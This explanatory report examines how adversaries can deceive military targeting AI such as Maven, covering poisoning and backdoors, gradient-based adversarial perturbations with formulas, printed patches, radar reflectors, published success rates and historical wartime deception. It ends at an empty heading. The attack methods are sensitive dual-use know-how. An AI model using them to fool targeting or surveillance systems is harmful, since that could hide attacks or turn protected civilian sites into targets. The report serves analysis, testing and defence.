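# Deceiving military AI with manipulated data: hidden attacks, false targets and how to detect them

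## How targeting AI reaches a judgement and where false data can enter

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications, and to propose which of them to attack. The practice began because American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts had time to watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven so that software could review the footage first. Maven's main software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

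An opponent who knows that software examines the data before people do has a reason to give it false data. Paint on a vehicle, a doctored training image or a wrong database entry can lead the software to miss preparations for an attack, or to mark a hospital or school as a military target. In this report, the deployer is the party that uses the AI system, and the deceiver is the party that manipulates data to mislead it.

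### Software that recommends, weapons that select

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people who decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both can use the same image-recognition model, but in a decision-support system a false label can lead to an attack only if a person acts on it.

The US Maven Smart System is a decision-support software platform, with Palantir as its main integrator. "Maven" alone refers to the whole Pentagon programme, which also develops automated target recognition. A Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official there said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. On 1 October, the Marine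 Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). All these users work from one synchronised picture, so a false entry in it can reach many of them.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of this type that Israel uses. Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address, and Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Ukraine has Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

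Autonomous weapons predate the current wave of AI. Wood and colleagues cite the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emitters, and an American anti-ship missile that can pick one vessel out of a group. Ukrainian firms now sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states in one passage that nobody has fielded it end to end, and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

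International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same disagreement around the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons. These definitions affect which systems must be protected against deception. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, calls for AI in weapon systems to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", but exempts systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, conclude that the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. On that reading, the 2023 text requires a missile's onboard software to resist spoofing, but not the platform that proposed the missile's target. In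 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and CSIS's paper on autonomy calls for the new definition to cover the software that directs weapons.

### From sensor to strike

In this invented example, a truck carrying a missile launcher under a tarpaulin is parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. The steps below follow public accounts of Maven and an illustrative case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

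**Collection.** A drone films the truck. A satellite passes over and images it with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works day or night and through cloud. A listening post picks up a radio nearby. Each sensor delivers numbers with a time and a position, and every later step depends on the time and position as much as on the image. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources through Maven, and CSIS's industry contacts say the figure has grown considerably since.

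**Detection.** The video goes to a detector, a model that locates objects in sensor data and gives each a label and a confidence score. Its developers trained it on many images in which people had marked the objects, adjusting the model until its output matched those marks. In each new frame, the detector scores every region against the labels used in training. Here it draws a box around the truck with "missile launcher, 0.82". On a Maven screen the box is yellow, and an analyst can confirm or reject the label. If a kind of object was missing from the training images, the detector tends to give it the closest available label or draw no box around it.

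**Fusion.** The software puts the detection on a map beside the radar image and the radio intercept, and treats reports close together in place and time as coming from one object. Staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that gathering the data took 97 per cent of the time and left 3 per cent for analysis. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. A mistaken match can also add false support for the launcher without any deception, for example if the radio belongs to a delivery van 200 metres away.

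**Comparison with records.** The next step checks the truck's position against databases of known military sites and equipment, and against the no-strike list, a military database of places that must not be attacked. A protected site is one that the law of war shields from attack. Civilian places such as schools are protected as long as they make no effective contribution to military action. A school can lose its protection if troops use it as a firing position. A hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its medical role and, as a rule, ignores a warning to stop. The list contains only what people have entered, so if the warehouse became a clinic last spring and nobody recorded the change, the check will find no protected site there.

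**Nomination.** A target nomination is a proposal by a person or a system to attack a particular object or person. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, the analysts receive a ranked list that gives each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to nearby civilians. Maven also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can look for patterns across thousands of detections and answer questions in plain English. Through these models, documents and messages become inputs to a targeting judgement, alongside images.

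**Approval.** An analyst picks the truck and asks for strike options. The system ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a commander decides whether to strike, with advice from a military lawyer. By this point the truck appears only as a row in a table, and anyone who wants to see the original frame has to retrieve it.

Sources disagree about how much this human step catches. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. It quotes an assessment of exercises in which a cell of about 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but gives no error rate for either cell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a researcher who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Public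 sources document speed well but not accuracy, so they give little reason to assume that a reviewer will notice planted false data.

**Strike.** The user orders the attack and watches the result through the same feeds. Klare writes that Maven can then take in damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistaken report about this strike can therefore affect the next one.

### Where to set the confidence threshold

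Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which a detection counts. A false positive is an object wrongly labelled as a military target. A false negative is a military target or attack that the system misses. For a given detector, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The table uses invented numbers for a detector that has scored 1,000 objects, of which 50 are launchers and 950 are harmless objects such as buses and farm machines.

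| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed (false negatives) | Harmless objects flagged (false positives) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 2 | 190 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 44 | 6 | 66 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 36 | 14 | 18 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags only 7 per cent of harmless objects, but most of its flags are still wrong because harmless objects are so much more common than launchers. The false-alarm rate alone therefore tells a tester very little about what share of the flags an analyst sees will be wrong.

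The table also shows why a score is not a probability. Of the 32 objects that scored between 0.7 and 0.9, 16 were launchers and 16 were harmless, so an object scoring about 0.8 had an even chance of being a launcher. We should treat our truck's score of 0.82 as no better than an even chance until someone has compared the detector's scores with known outcomes in similar conditions.

All these are honest errors. A deceiver wants to push one chosen object across the line.

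### Four places where false data can enter

The minimum access a deceiver needs is to **the physical scene or signal**. The deceiver must be able to change something the sensor will observe or transmit something its receiver will pick up, but needs no password. Netting and inflatable decoys work this way on both people and software. Trained models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that acts as an adversarial example when a sensor captures it. False satellite-navigation signals are also in this category, since they can attach a wrong position to a good image. The effect appears at once and lasts while the object is in view or the transmitter is on, although the false detection may remain in a database.

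Poisoning means altering **the training data** so that the finished model makes errors. The deceiver must get access to the data before training, through a job labelling images, a contribution to a public collection that developers copy, or a break-in at a contractor. Large datasets are hard to check. Wood and colleagues mention a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. One person viewing each frame for ten seconds would need about 2,200 hours. The damage shows only after the model enters service, perhaps months or years later. It may not show even then if the deceiver has planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people trying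 to provoke it.

The access needed to falsify **stored records and reports** varies greatly. Changing an entry in a classified target database takes an insider or a serious intrusion, while sending in a false report may take only a phone. Delta accepts civilians' sightings through chatbots such as eVorog, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example includes social media posts among its sources. A deceiver can also stage a radio conversation for an enemy who is known to be listening. The false data takes effect when someone next uses the record, which could be minutes or years later. Records can also be wrong without any deception. Klare reports that the US military's preliminary account of its February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, points to outdated intelligence maps.

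The last point of attack is **the data links** that carry images, positions and orders between sensors, software, people and weapons. Jamming a link takes a strong enough transmitter within range. Altering a message so that the receiver accepts it is much harder, because the deceiver must get inside the network or defeat its encryption. Both take effect immediately. Jamming removes true data without adding false data. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, as CSIS's paper on autonomy stresses. If a drone has a last-mile module, jamming the link leaves the final choice to the onboard detector, and no person can then catch a false label.

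### Hiding a real target and creating a false one

The deceiver may want the AI to miss the launcher, which would be a deliberate false negative, or to mistake a school bus for a launcher, which would be a deliberate false positive. One of these errors is harder to cause than the other.

Suppose the detector can assign any of ten labels, only one of them military, or report nothing. A launcher then has ten possible wrong answers, and every one of them hides it, so the deceiver can settle for any error. A bus also has ten possible wrong answers, but only "launcher" makes it a target. Making the bus a target therefore takes a specified error, a manipulation that aims at one particular wrong label (the technical literature calls this "targeted", which is easily confused with military targeting). Hiding can also require a specified error, for instance when a launcher has to pass for an ambulance.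 At this stage, though, drawing fire onto a protected site is usually harder than hiding a military object.

A commander who raises the threshold to spare civilians also makes it easier to hide real targets. With the threshold at 0.5, an attacker has to lower our truck's score by more than 0.32 to hide it. At 0.8, a drop of just over 0.02 is enough. A bus that scores 0.10 has to gain 0.40 to be classed as a target when the threshold is 0.5, and 0.70 when it is 0.8.

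The rule for combining sensors also affects which deception is easier. Suppose a given trick fools each of two otherwise perfect sensors 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If a nomination requires both to report a launcher, an attempt to create a false one succeeds 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and an attempt to hide a real one succeeds 51 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), because fooling either sensor is enough. If one report suffices, creating a false launcher succeeds 51 per cent of the time and hiding a real one 9 per cent. If both "sensors" repeat the same original report, the second adds no information, and either deception succeeds 30 per cent of the time under either rule.

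## Judging the threat from altered images and radar returns

To move an object's score across a detector's threshold, a deceiver can cover the object, disguise it as something else, or calculate which changes to its image will affect the score most. Adversarial examples differ from ordinary camouflage because they use calculated changes. In published tests, their success rates have ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on whether the deceiver can edit the image file or only the object, and on how much the deceiver knows about the model.

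### Why many small changes add up

The simplest model that can score an image multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A hypothetical model of this kind might look for missile launchers in images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The usual formula for turning a score into a confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts a score of −1 to 27 per cent, 0 to 50 per cent and +1 to 73 per cent.

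A picture of a bus scores −1. Someone who knows the weights adds 0.02 to the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every pixel with a negative weight. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score. But together the 10,000 changes raise the score by 2, to 1, and the model's confidence that the bus is a launcher goes from 27 to 73 per cent. Each pixel has moved by about five steps on the scale of 0 to 255 that image files use, which few people would notice.

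Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel, the typical total is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, and the confidence stays at 27 per cent. The chosen change is 100 times as effective as the noise, and with a million pixels it would be 1,000 times as effective. So a detector that works well on grainy or shaky footage may still fail against a deliberately chosen change.

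Real detectors show the same gap. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes an attack on a detector using thermal video of tanks, other military vehicles and two civilian cars at 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The researchers added one faint pattern to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right, fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength lowered it by less than 1 per cent. A pattern fitted to only two of the vehicle types also worked on the other seven. However, the researchers had complete knowledge of the detector, and a deceiver would have to break into the camera's feed to insert the pattern, because painting a vehicle would not achieve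 this.

### Finding the change in a real model

A neural network has many layers, so no pixel has a single fixed weight, but an attacker can use the gradient instead. Developers train a network by adjusting it to reduce its loss, L(x, y), which measures how far the output for image x is from the label y. An attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.

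To cause any error, the deceiver raises the loss for the true label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction, up or down. To cause a specified error, the deceiver lowers the loss for the wanted label t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

In the toy model, these formulas give exactly the change described above, because the signs of the gradient follow the signs of the weights. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states the same two aims for software that classifies aerial and satellite images. In a real network, the gradient is accurate only close to the starting image, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and limit the total change in each pixel to ε.

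### Attacking a model from outside

An opponent will rarely have the deployer's model. They could send it many inputs and learn from its answers, but an outsider has few chances to do this with a classified system. The other option is to train a substitute model, calculate a change to the input that fools it, and rely on the same change to fool the real model, which is called transfer. Transfer is possible because models that learn the same task from similar images tend to learn similar features.

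In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network to sort everyday photographs into ten classes, which it did with 73 per cent accuracy, and attacked it with the one-step formula above.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
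|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy gained the defender 10 percentage points, but the model was still useless. Tests closer to military use show a bigger benefit. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, put digital patches on images of explosive-laden drone boats as a shore camera would see them. The patches hid the boat in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the detector or had a closely related one, and in 5 to 8 per cent when the detector had a different design. These figures are rough because there were only 33 to 37 images per detector, but the drop is large.

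A deployer can't count on keeping its model secret, though. Van Lier and colleagues list insiders, cyber theft and captured hardware as ways to obtain a model, and point out that attackers may already know much about a system built on an open-source model. Their own detector was a public model they had retrained on military vehicles.

### From edited files to printed patterns

An attacker who can touch only the object cannot make small changes to every pixel in the image. They can instead use an adversarial patch, which makes larger changes to a small area. In the toy model, changing each pixel in a 400-pixel square (4 per cent of the image) by 0.5 raises the score by 2. Anyone looking at the picture would see the patch, but an attacker can make one with a printer.

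A printed pattern has to work even though the deceiver can't choose the conditions in which a camera will see it. The standard solution, called expectation over transformation, is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once. At each step a computer pastes the pattern into the image with random angles, distances, lighting and printing errors, then adjusts it to improve the average result. The best-known example is a turtle that Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed in 2018, with a pattern on its shell that led a classifier to label it a rifle, as Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recount. It was an early sign that a harmless physical object could be labelled a weapon. The classifier's task was easier to subvert than a drone's, because it had to label a whole picture rather than find a small object in a landscape.

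Adversarial patterns are less effective when they must work from many views, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found in a simulated city in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They put decals two metres wide on vehicle roofs to attack a model that labels every pixel of an aerial image. A decal fitted to a single frame erased 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the decal covered. One that had to work for all vehicles and views erased 6.5 per cent, and only 3 per cent once they restricted it to a printable design. Testers who see a picture of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output should therefore ask how many frames the pattern had to work in.

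Images taken from higher up also show less detail. The decals were 2.0 metres wide and 256 coloured squares across. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, each pixel averages about seven squares in each direction (256 × 0.056 ÷ 2.0 = 7.2), so the model never receives the finest texture. The whole decal is 36 pixels wide at that resolution, and would be fewer than seven pixels wide in a satellite image with 30 centimetres of ground per pixel.

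### What tests from the air found

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. Patches added digitally to the footage cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches made the detectors mislocate the Jeep, but only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because above that the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The researchers judged the method infeasible for a mobile vehicle and suggested that at long range a patch might have to be the size of a football field.

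Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got a strong effect from higher up. They laid a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed from about 40 and 60 metres, in sun and shade, with the cars parked and moving. They too had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, an older model. The roof patches cut its confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of the normal value. If a patch did the same to the truck from the previous section, its score of 0.82 would fall to 0.28 or less, below even a threshold of 0.3. Printed strips on the ground around the car had worked best in digital tests, but outdoors they cut confidence only to 43 per cent of normal in one test and 75 per cent in another.

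The two studies used different cameras, detectors and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright. The patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. Altitude alone is a poor guide to this, because a longer lens restores the detail lost with distance. To fill 36 pixels in the satellite image above, the patch would have to be about 11 metres wide, which is too big for a truck but would fit on a warehouse roof or a large tarpaulin.

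A patch also covers part of the vehicle, and any covering can impair detection. In the digital tests by Woo and Lee, the calculated roof patch lowered average precision from 0.56 to 0.06, but a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 0.20. They attribute the loss mainly to the calculated pattern. The confidence figures support this, since confidence dropped by 73 per cent with the calculated patch and 29 per cent with the random one. But the precision figures don't, because the random pattern accounts for more than two thirds of the fall.

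Shrestha and colleagues subtracted this effect throughout by comparing each calculated decal with a plain design of equal size. Against four detectors, the calculated decals never beat the plain ones by more than 2.6 percentage points. Results varied far more for models that label every pixel: the same decals defeated one model on 67 to 77 per cent of the vehicles it could otherwise find, and another on less than 2 per cent. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. When they photographed printed decals on die-cast toy vehicles, none worked, but the trial was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13 per cent, so the result is consistent with the 12 per cent that the simulation had predicted.

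Poor printing does not reliably protect the deployer. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printer's palette was 46 per cent less colourful than the on-screen palette. Decals limited to the printer's palette did worse against two of the four detectors but better against three of the six pixel-labelling models with a fixed list of classes, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

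Weather isn't a dependable protection either. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light reduced the loss of confidence caused by the roof patch from 73 to 64 per cent. The same weather lowered the detector's average precision from 0.56 to 0.34 even without a patch, so it weakened the detector more than the attack. In Reifschneider's boat images, heavy glare and spray raised the patches' success by up to 22 percentage points. *ALLUDE* (2026) tested patterns that cover a whole car, in computer-generated scenes with nine kinds of weather and five camera paths. Some published patterns that worked at noon under a clear sky weakened when the weather or viewpoint changed, but one new pattern reduced detection to zero in all nine kinds of weather. This was a close-range simulation, and the pattern had been optimised to defeat the detector used.

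### Radar images

SAR builds an image from the echoes of its own radar pulses, and a pixel is bright where the ground or an object reflects strongly back towards the antenna. Vehicles and buildings tend to appear as clusters of bright points because they have many hard surfaces at right angles. The image changes greatly with the radar's viewing direction. It doesn't record colour, so a printed pattern has no effect on it. A deceiver has to change the echoes, using either a transmitter or objects that reflect radar.

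Most research uses corner reflectors. These cheap, portable devices are three metal plates joined at right angles, which bounce a radar pulse back the way it came. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot (30 centimetres) wide in radar scenes of military vehicles. The detector's average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.32 when they put a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, but didn't change when they scattered the reflectors at random. They still thought using reflectors was a poor tactic, because whoever deployed the detector could retrain it and the bright spots would attract attention.

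Effective changes tend to be more visible in radar images than in photographs. A photograph has detail almost everywhere, so an attacker can spread small changes across it, as in the toy example. A radar image of a vehicle carries much less information, most of it in a few bright points on a grainy background, so the changes have to be stronger. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *SRAW-Attack* and tried to get round the problem by bending the image slightly, more in the background than on the vehicle. Their method caused errors in 79 per cent of cases on average across eight models. The altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from the eight other methods they compared, but still scored only 0.57 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They altered only image files, and describe altering a real scene as a future challenge.

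It is less clear that the visibility of an alteration matters. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAIPAS* that people find radar images so hard to read that a deceiver has little need to be subtle. An untrained user who sees only the software's label will notice nothing, but a trained analyst who opens the image may well ask what the bright spots are and could send a camera to look.

Lemeire and colleagues also dropped earlier work's unrealistic assumption that the deceiver knows where the radar will be. They simulated reflectors on and around a vehicle and had a computer search for positions that would cause errors from every direction. Four reflectors caused an error in 69 per cent of images, and eight in 82 per cent. Four reflectors at random positions caused errors in 7 per cent, so the result doesn't come merely from adding bright spots. When the deceiver knew the exact viewing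 angle, a single reflector caused errors in up to 99 per cent. The simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector. It also assumed exact placement, which would be lost if the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings.

Both studies used MSTAR, a 1990s American collection of close-cropped radar images of ten vehicle types, and counted any wrong label as a success. Eight of the ten types are combat vehicles, and the others are a military truck and a bulldozer. If the model labels a T-72 tank as a T-62 tank, that counts as a success, although the tank would remain a target. The high success rates therefore overstate how often a vehicle would be left off a target list. They also come entirely from simulation. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack with a real radar flying over real reflectors.

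### Whether a false target is harder to create

Hiding an object should be easier than causing a specified error, because more of the possible answers suit the deceiver. The gap between the labels' scores also matters. Suppose the toy model has a separate set of weights for each label, and any two sets differ by 0.01 at every pixel. A change of ε per pixel can then close a gap of 100ε between two labels. If "bus" leads "van" by 0.5 and "launcher" by 3, changing the label to "van" takes 0.005 per pixel, while changing it to "launcher" takes 0.03, six times as much. The gap might be very small for a civilian lorry of the same make as the launcher's chassis, since the objects most at risk of a false label are those that already look like targets.

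*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the field, states as a general rule that causing a specific error takes a finer understanding of the model than causing just any error. Reifschneider used the same method for both aims, which allows a direct comparison. Patches hid the hostile boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts but never, in 420 attempts, got it labelled as a harmless craft. If those attempts were independent, the true rate of such mislabelling would very probably be below 1 per cent. However, they reused a few dozen images, so the upper limit is higher than that.

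Causing a specified error is usually harder than causing just any error, but some experiments show that it should not be treated as impractical. Reifschneider cites one in which Shapira and colleagues used a patch to make a detector label a car as a bus, with success in more than 90 per cent of both digital and physical trials. The similarity between cars and buses may explain that result, but a turtle has also been misclassified as a rifle, which it does not resemble.

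Video can even reverse which is harder, hiding a real target or creating a false one. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculate that a patch which hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames still lets the detector find it once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. If the detector mistakes a bus for a launcher in only 1 per cent of frames, the false launcher also appears every 3.3 seconds. When a system raises an alert on a single frame, hiding is very hard and creating false targets is easy. Requiring many frames in a row reverses this. In practice, errors cluster because neighbouring frames show the object from nearly the same angle, so both missed detections and false alerts would come in longer runs.

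The deceiver may also get several tries, so a trick that rarely works can be enough for someone who doesn't mind which civilian vehicle is hit. If a trick makes the system mistake only 2 per cent of buses for launchers, and each try is independent, the chance that it works on at least one of 50 buses is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

None of these studies tested whether software can be made to label a harmless object in an aerial or radar image as a military target, which is the case that matters most for protected sites. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues deliberately left false positives for later work. Most of the other tests measured whether objects could be hidden, and the radar studies counted errors of any kind. A commander therefore can't cite the weak results for printed patches as evidence that a false target is unlikely, and an investigator can't use them to rule one out.

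### What a second kind of sensor changes

One calculated pattern seldom works on two kinds of sensor. A pattern that van Lier and colleagues made for daytime thermal video reduced detectors' precision by as much as 97 per cent on that video, but by 29 per cent on visible-light video. A pattern made for visible light reduced the precision of thermal detectors by only 2 to 7 per cent. Printed patterns do not affect radar. Anyone trying to deceive several sensors therefore has to prepare several deceptions and make them match in place and time.

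Comparing sensors helps most against attacks that hide an object. If radar tracks a boat that the camera doesn't report, the mismatch can raise an alarm and draw attention to the boat. Reifschneider assumes a check of this kind.

The same check doesn't catch a false label. The radar confirms that something is at the bus's position, because the bus is there, but an ordinary radar track gives position and speed, not the type of vehicle. If the screen shows a launcher supported by "two sensors", the camera may be the only one that identified it as a launcher. Before counting sensors, a reviewer needs to know which of them identified the object and which only detected it.

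A SAR image that shows the vehicle's shape can supply a second identification. If three sensors each identify the object, and a trick fools each of them 30 per cent of the time, a majority vote lowers the trick's chance of success from 30 to 22 per cent (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), whether it hides a real target or creates a false one. This holds only if the sensors fail independently, and they may not. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and by their account two of the three failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, though nobody was trying to deceive them.

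A full-size decoy with the right shape, metal and heat can also fool every sensor at once, and its builder doesn't need to know anything about the model. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such conventional methods are often cheaper and more effective than calculated patterns.

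## What deception of sensors in real wars shows

The best-documented wartime deceptions relied on selective reports, dummy guns, old tyres, white paint and invented ship positions, and none used a pattern calculated to fool a particular AI model.

The evidence for these cases varies in strength. We call a point confirmed if the deceiver's own records or independent evidence establish it, officially alleged if a government or armed force asserts it without publishing proof, and inferred if outsiders have deduced it. Often we can confirm what the deceiver did but can only infer the purpose or the effect.

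### Britain's reports about the V-weapons

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, which were early cruise missiles, at London from about 200 km away. The launch crews couldn't see where the bombs fell and depended mainly on spies in England to tell them, but Britain controlled those spies. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised them, describes in *The Double-Cross System* how Britain used their reports to try to change where the bombs landed.

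Most V-1s were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. British planners wanted the Germans to shorten the range further, so that more bombs would fall before reaching the most crowded districts. The agents couldn't invent impacts, because Germany would soon hear from other sources about any real hit on somewhere like St Paul's Cathedral. They exaggerated the number of bombs falling in the north and west, and kept quiet where they could about those in the south and east. According to *Doodlebug Summer* (telescoper, 2014), the agent known as Garbo sent accurate reports, but only about bombs that fell to the north-west.

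Accurate reports can mislead if the sender chooses which ones to send. Suppose six bombs land 7, 5, 3 and 1 km short of the aiming point and 1 and 3 km beyond it. On average, they land 2 km short. An agent who reports only the last two leads the crew to think the bombs are landing 2 km too far on average. If the crew shortens the range by 2 km, the bombs will land 4 km short on average. Checking the reports one by one wouldn't reveal the trick, because each is true.

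V-2 rockets, which arrived from September, required a different method because the Germans could calculate when each one landed. The agents reported real impacts in central London, but gave them the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The British also had to allow for Ostro, a spy they didn't control. His reports were almost entirely false, but the Germans believed him. During the V-1 attacks, the British plotted his reports on a map, then sent extra reports to move the average reported location to the point they wanted.

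Evidence confirms that the operation took place and that the Germans believed it. A captured German map, based on two weeks of agents' reports, showed the average point of impact near Charing Cross, where the British wanted them to think it was. The Germans never uncovered the deception during the war. German controllers were still sending friendly messages to one agent on 2 May 1945, hours before Hamburg fell.

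The deception's effect is less certain. Masterman credits it with helping to save many thousands of lives, but Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, conclude that it didn't significantly change where the V-1s fell. The average impact of the main attack was in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, the assumed aiming point. The guidance system could have produced that error without any deception, since it was less than 4 per cent of the distance flown. German missile officers also said that they never changed their aiming points, and telescoper notes that some V-1s carried radio transmitters that showed the Germans where they landed. The evidence that deception worked is stronger for the V-2. In four weeks of early 1945, the average impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended outside the London region, although the timing alone doesn't prove that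 the reports caused the shift.

The plan meant steering bombs from some civilians towards others. Inner London south of the Thames had about two thirds of the population density of the area to the north, so moving a bomb south would on average endanger a third fewer people. The military chiefs argued that the bombs had to fall somewhere. The Cabinet at first rejected the plan, calling it "a serious matter to assume any direct degree of responsibility" for where the bombs fell. It relented in mid-August, after two months of attacks.

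Coincidence can also make a false report more convincing. In 1945 another British-controlled agent told the Germans about minefields that didn't exist. A U-boat then struck a real mine in the same general area. The Germans took this as confirmation and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines.

### Counting decoys in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, partly to destroy its army units in Kosovo. NATO pilots stayed high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. One of them, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalls flying above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) and seeing more decoys as the war went on. The pilot also saw Serbian troops driving civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking.

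Afterwards General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had about 200 people check what the pilots had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) reports that aircrews had claimed just under 2,000 hits on vehicles and guns. The team accepted a claim only if a second source supported it, such as cockpit video, later images or an inspection on the ground, and about half failed this test. The team's total was one of several rival counts.

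| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serb military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO study, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The study found that 25 of 1,102 validated strikes, about 2 per cent, had hit decoys. Because the side that was fooled reported this, we can treat it as confirmed that the decoys drew bombs. But 25 is a minimum, because the analysts could count a decoy only if some source revealed it, and they may have counted a very convincing one as a real tank. Inspectors reached Kosovo in early July, after the Yugoslav army had spent up to ten days removing equipment, and Clark presented the results in mid-September, three months after the bombing ended.

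The two lowest counts are probably wrong, because the inspectors found 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns even at that late stage. NATO's own figure is harder to judge. In *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, Fisk (1999) reported that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Clark estimated that there had been 350 in Kosovo. Subtracting NATO's 93 leaves 257, which is consistent with the officers' count only if almost no tanks left later or Clark's estimate was too low. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the magazine's defence of the study, had also advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign.

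### Tyres and painted aircraft

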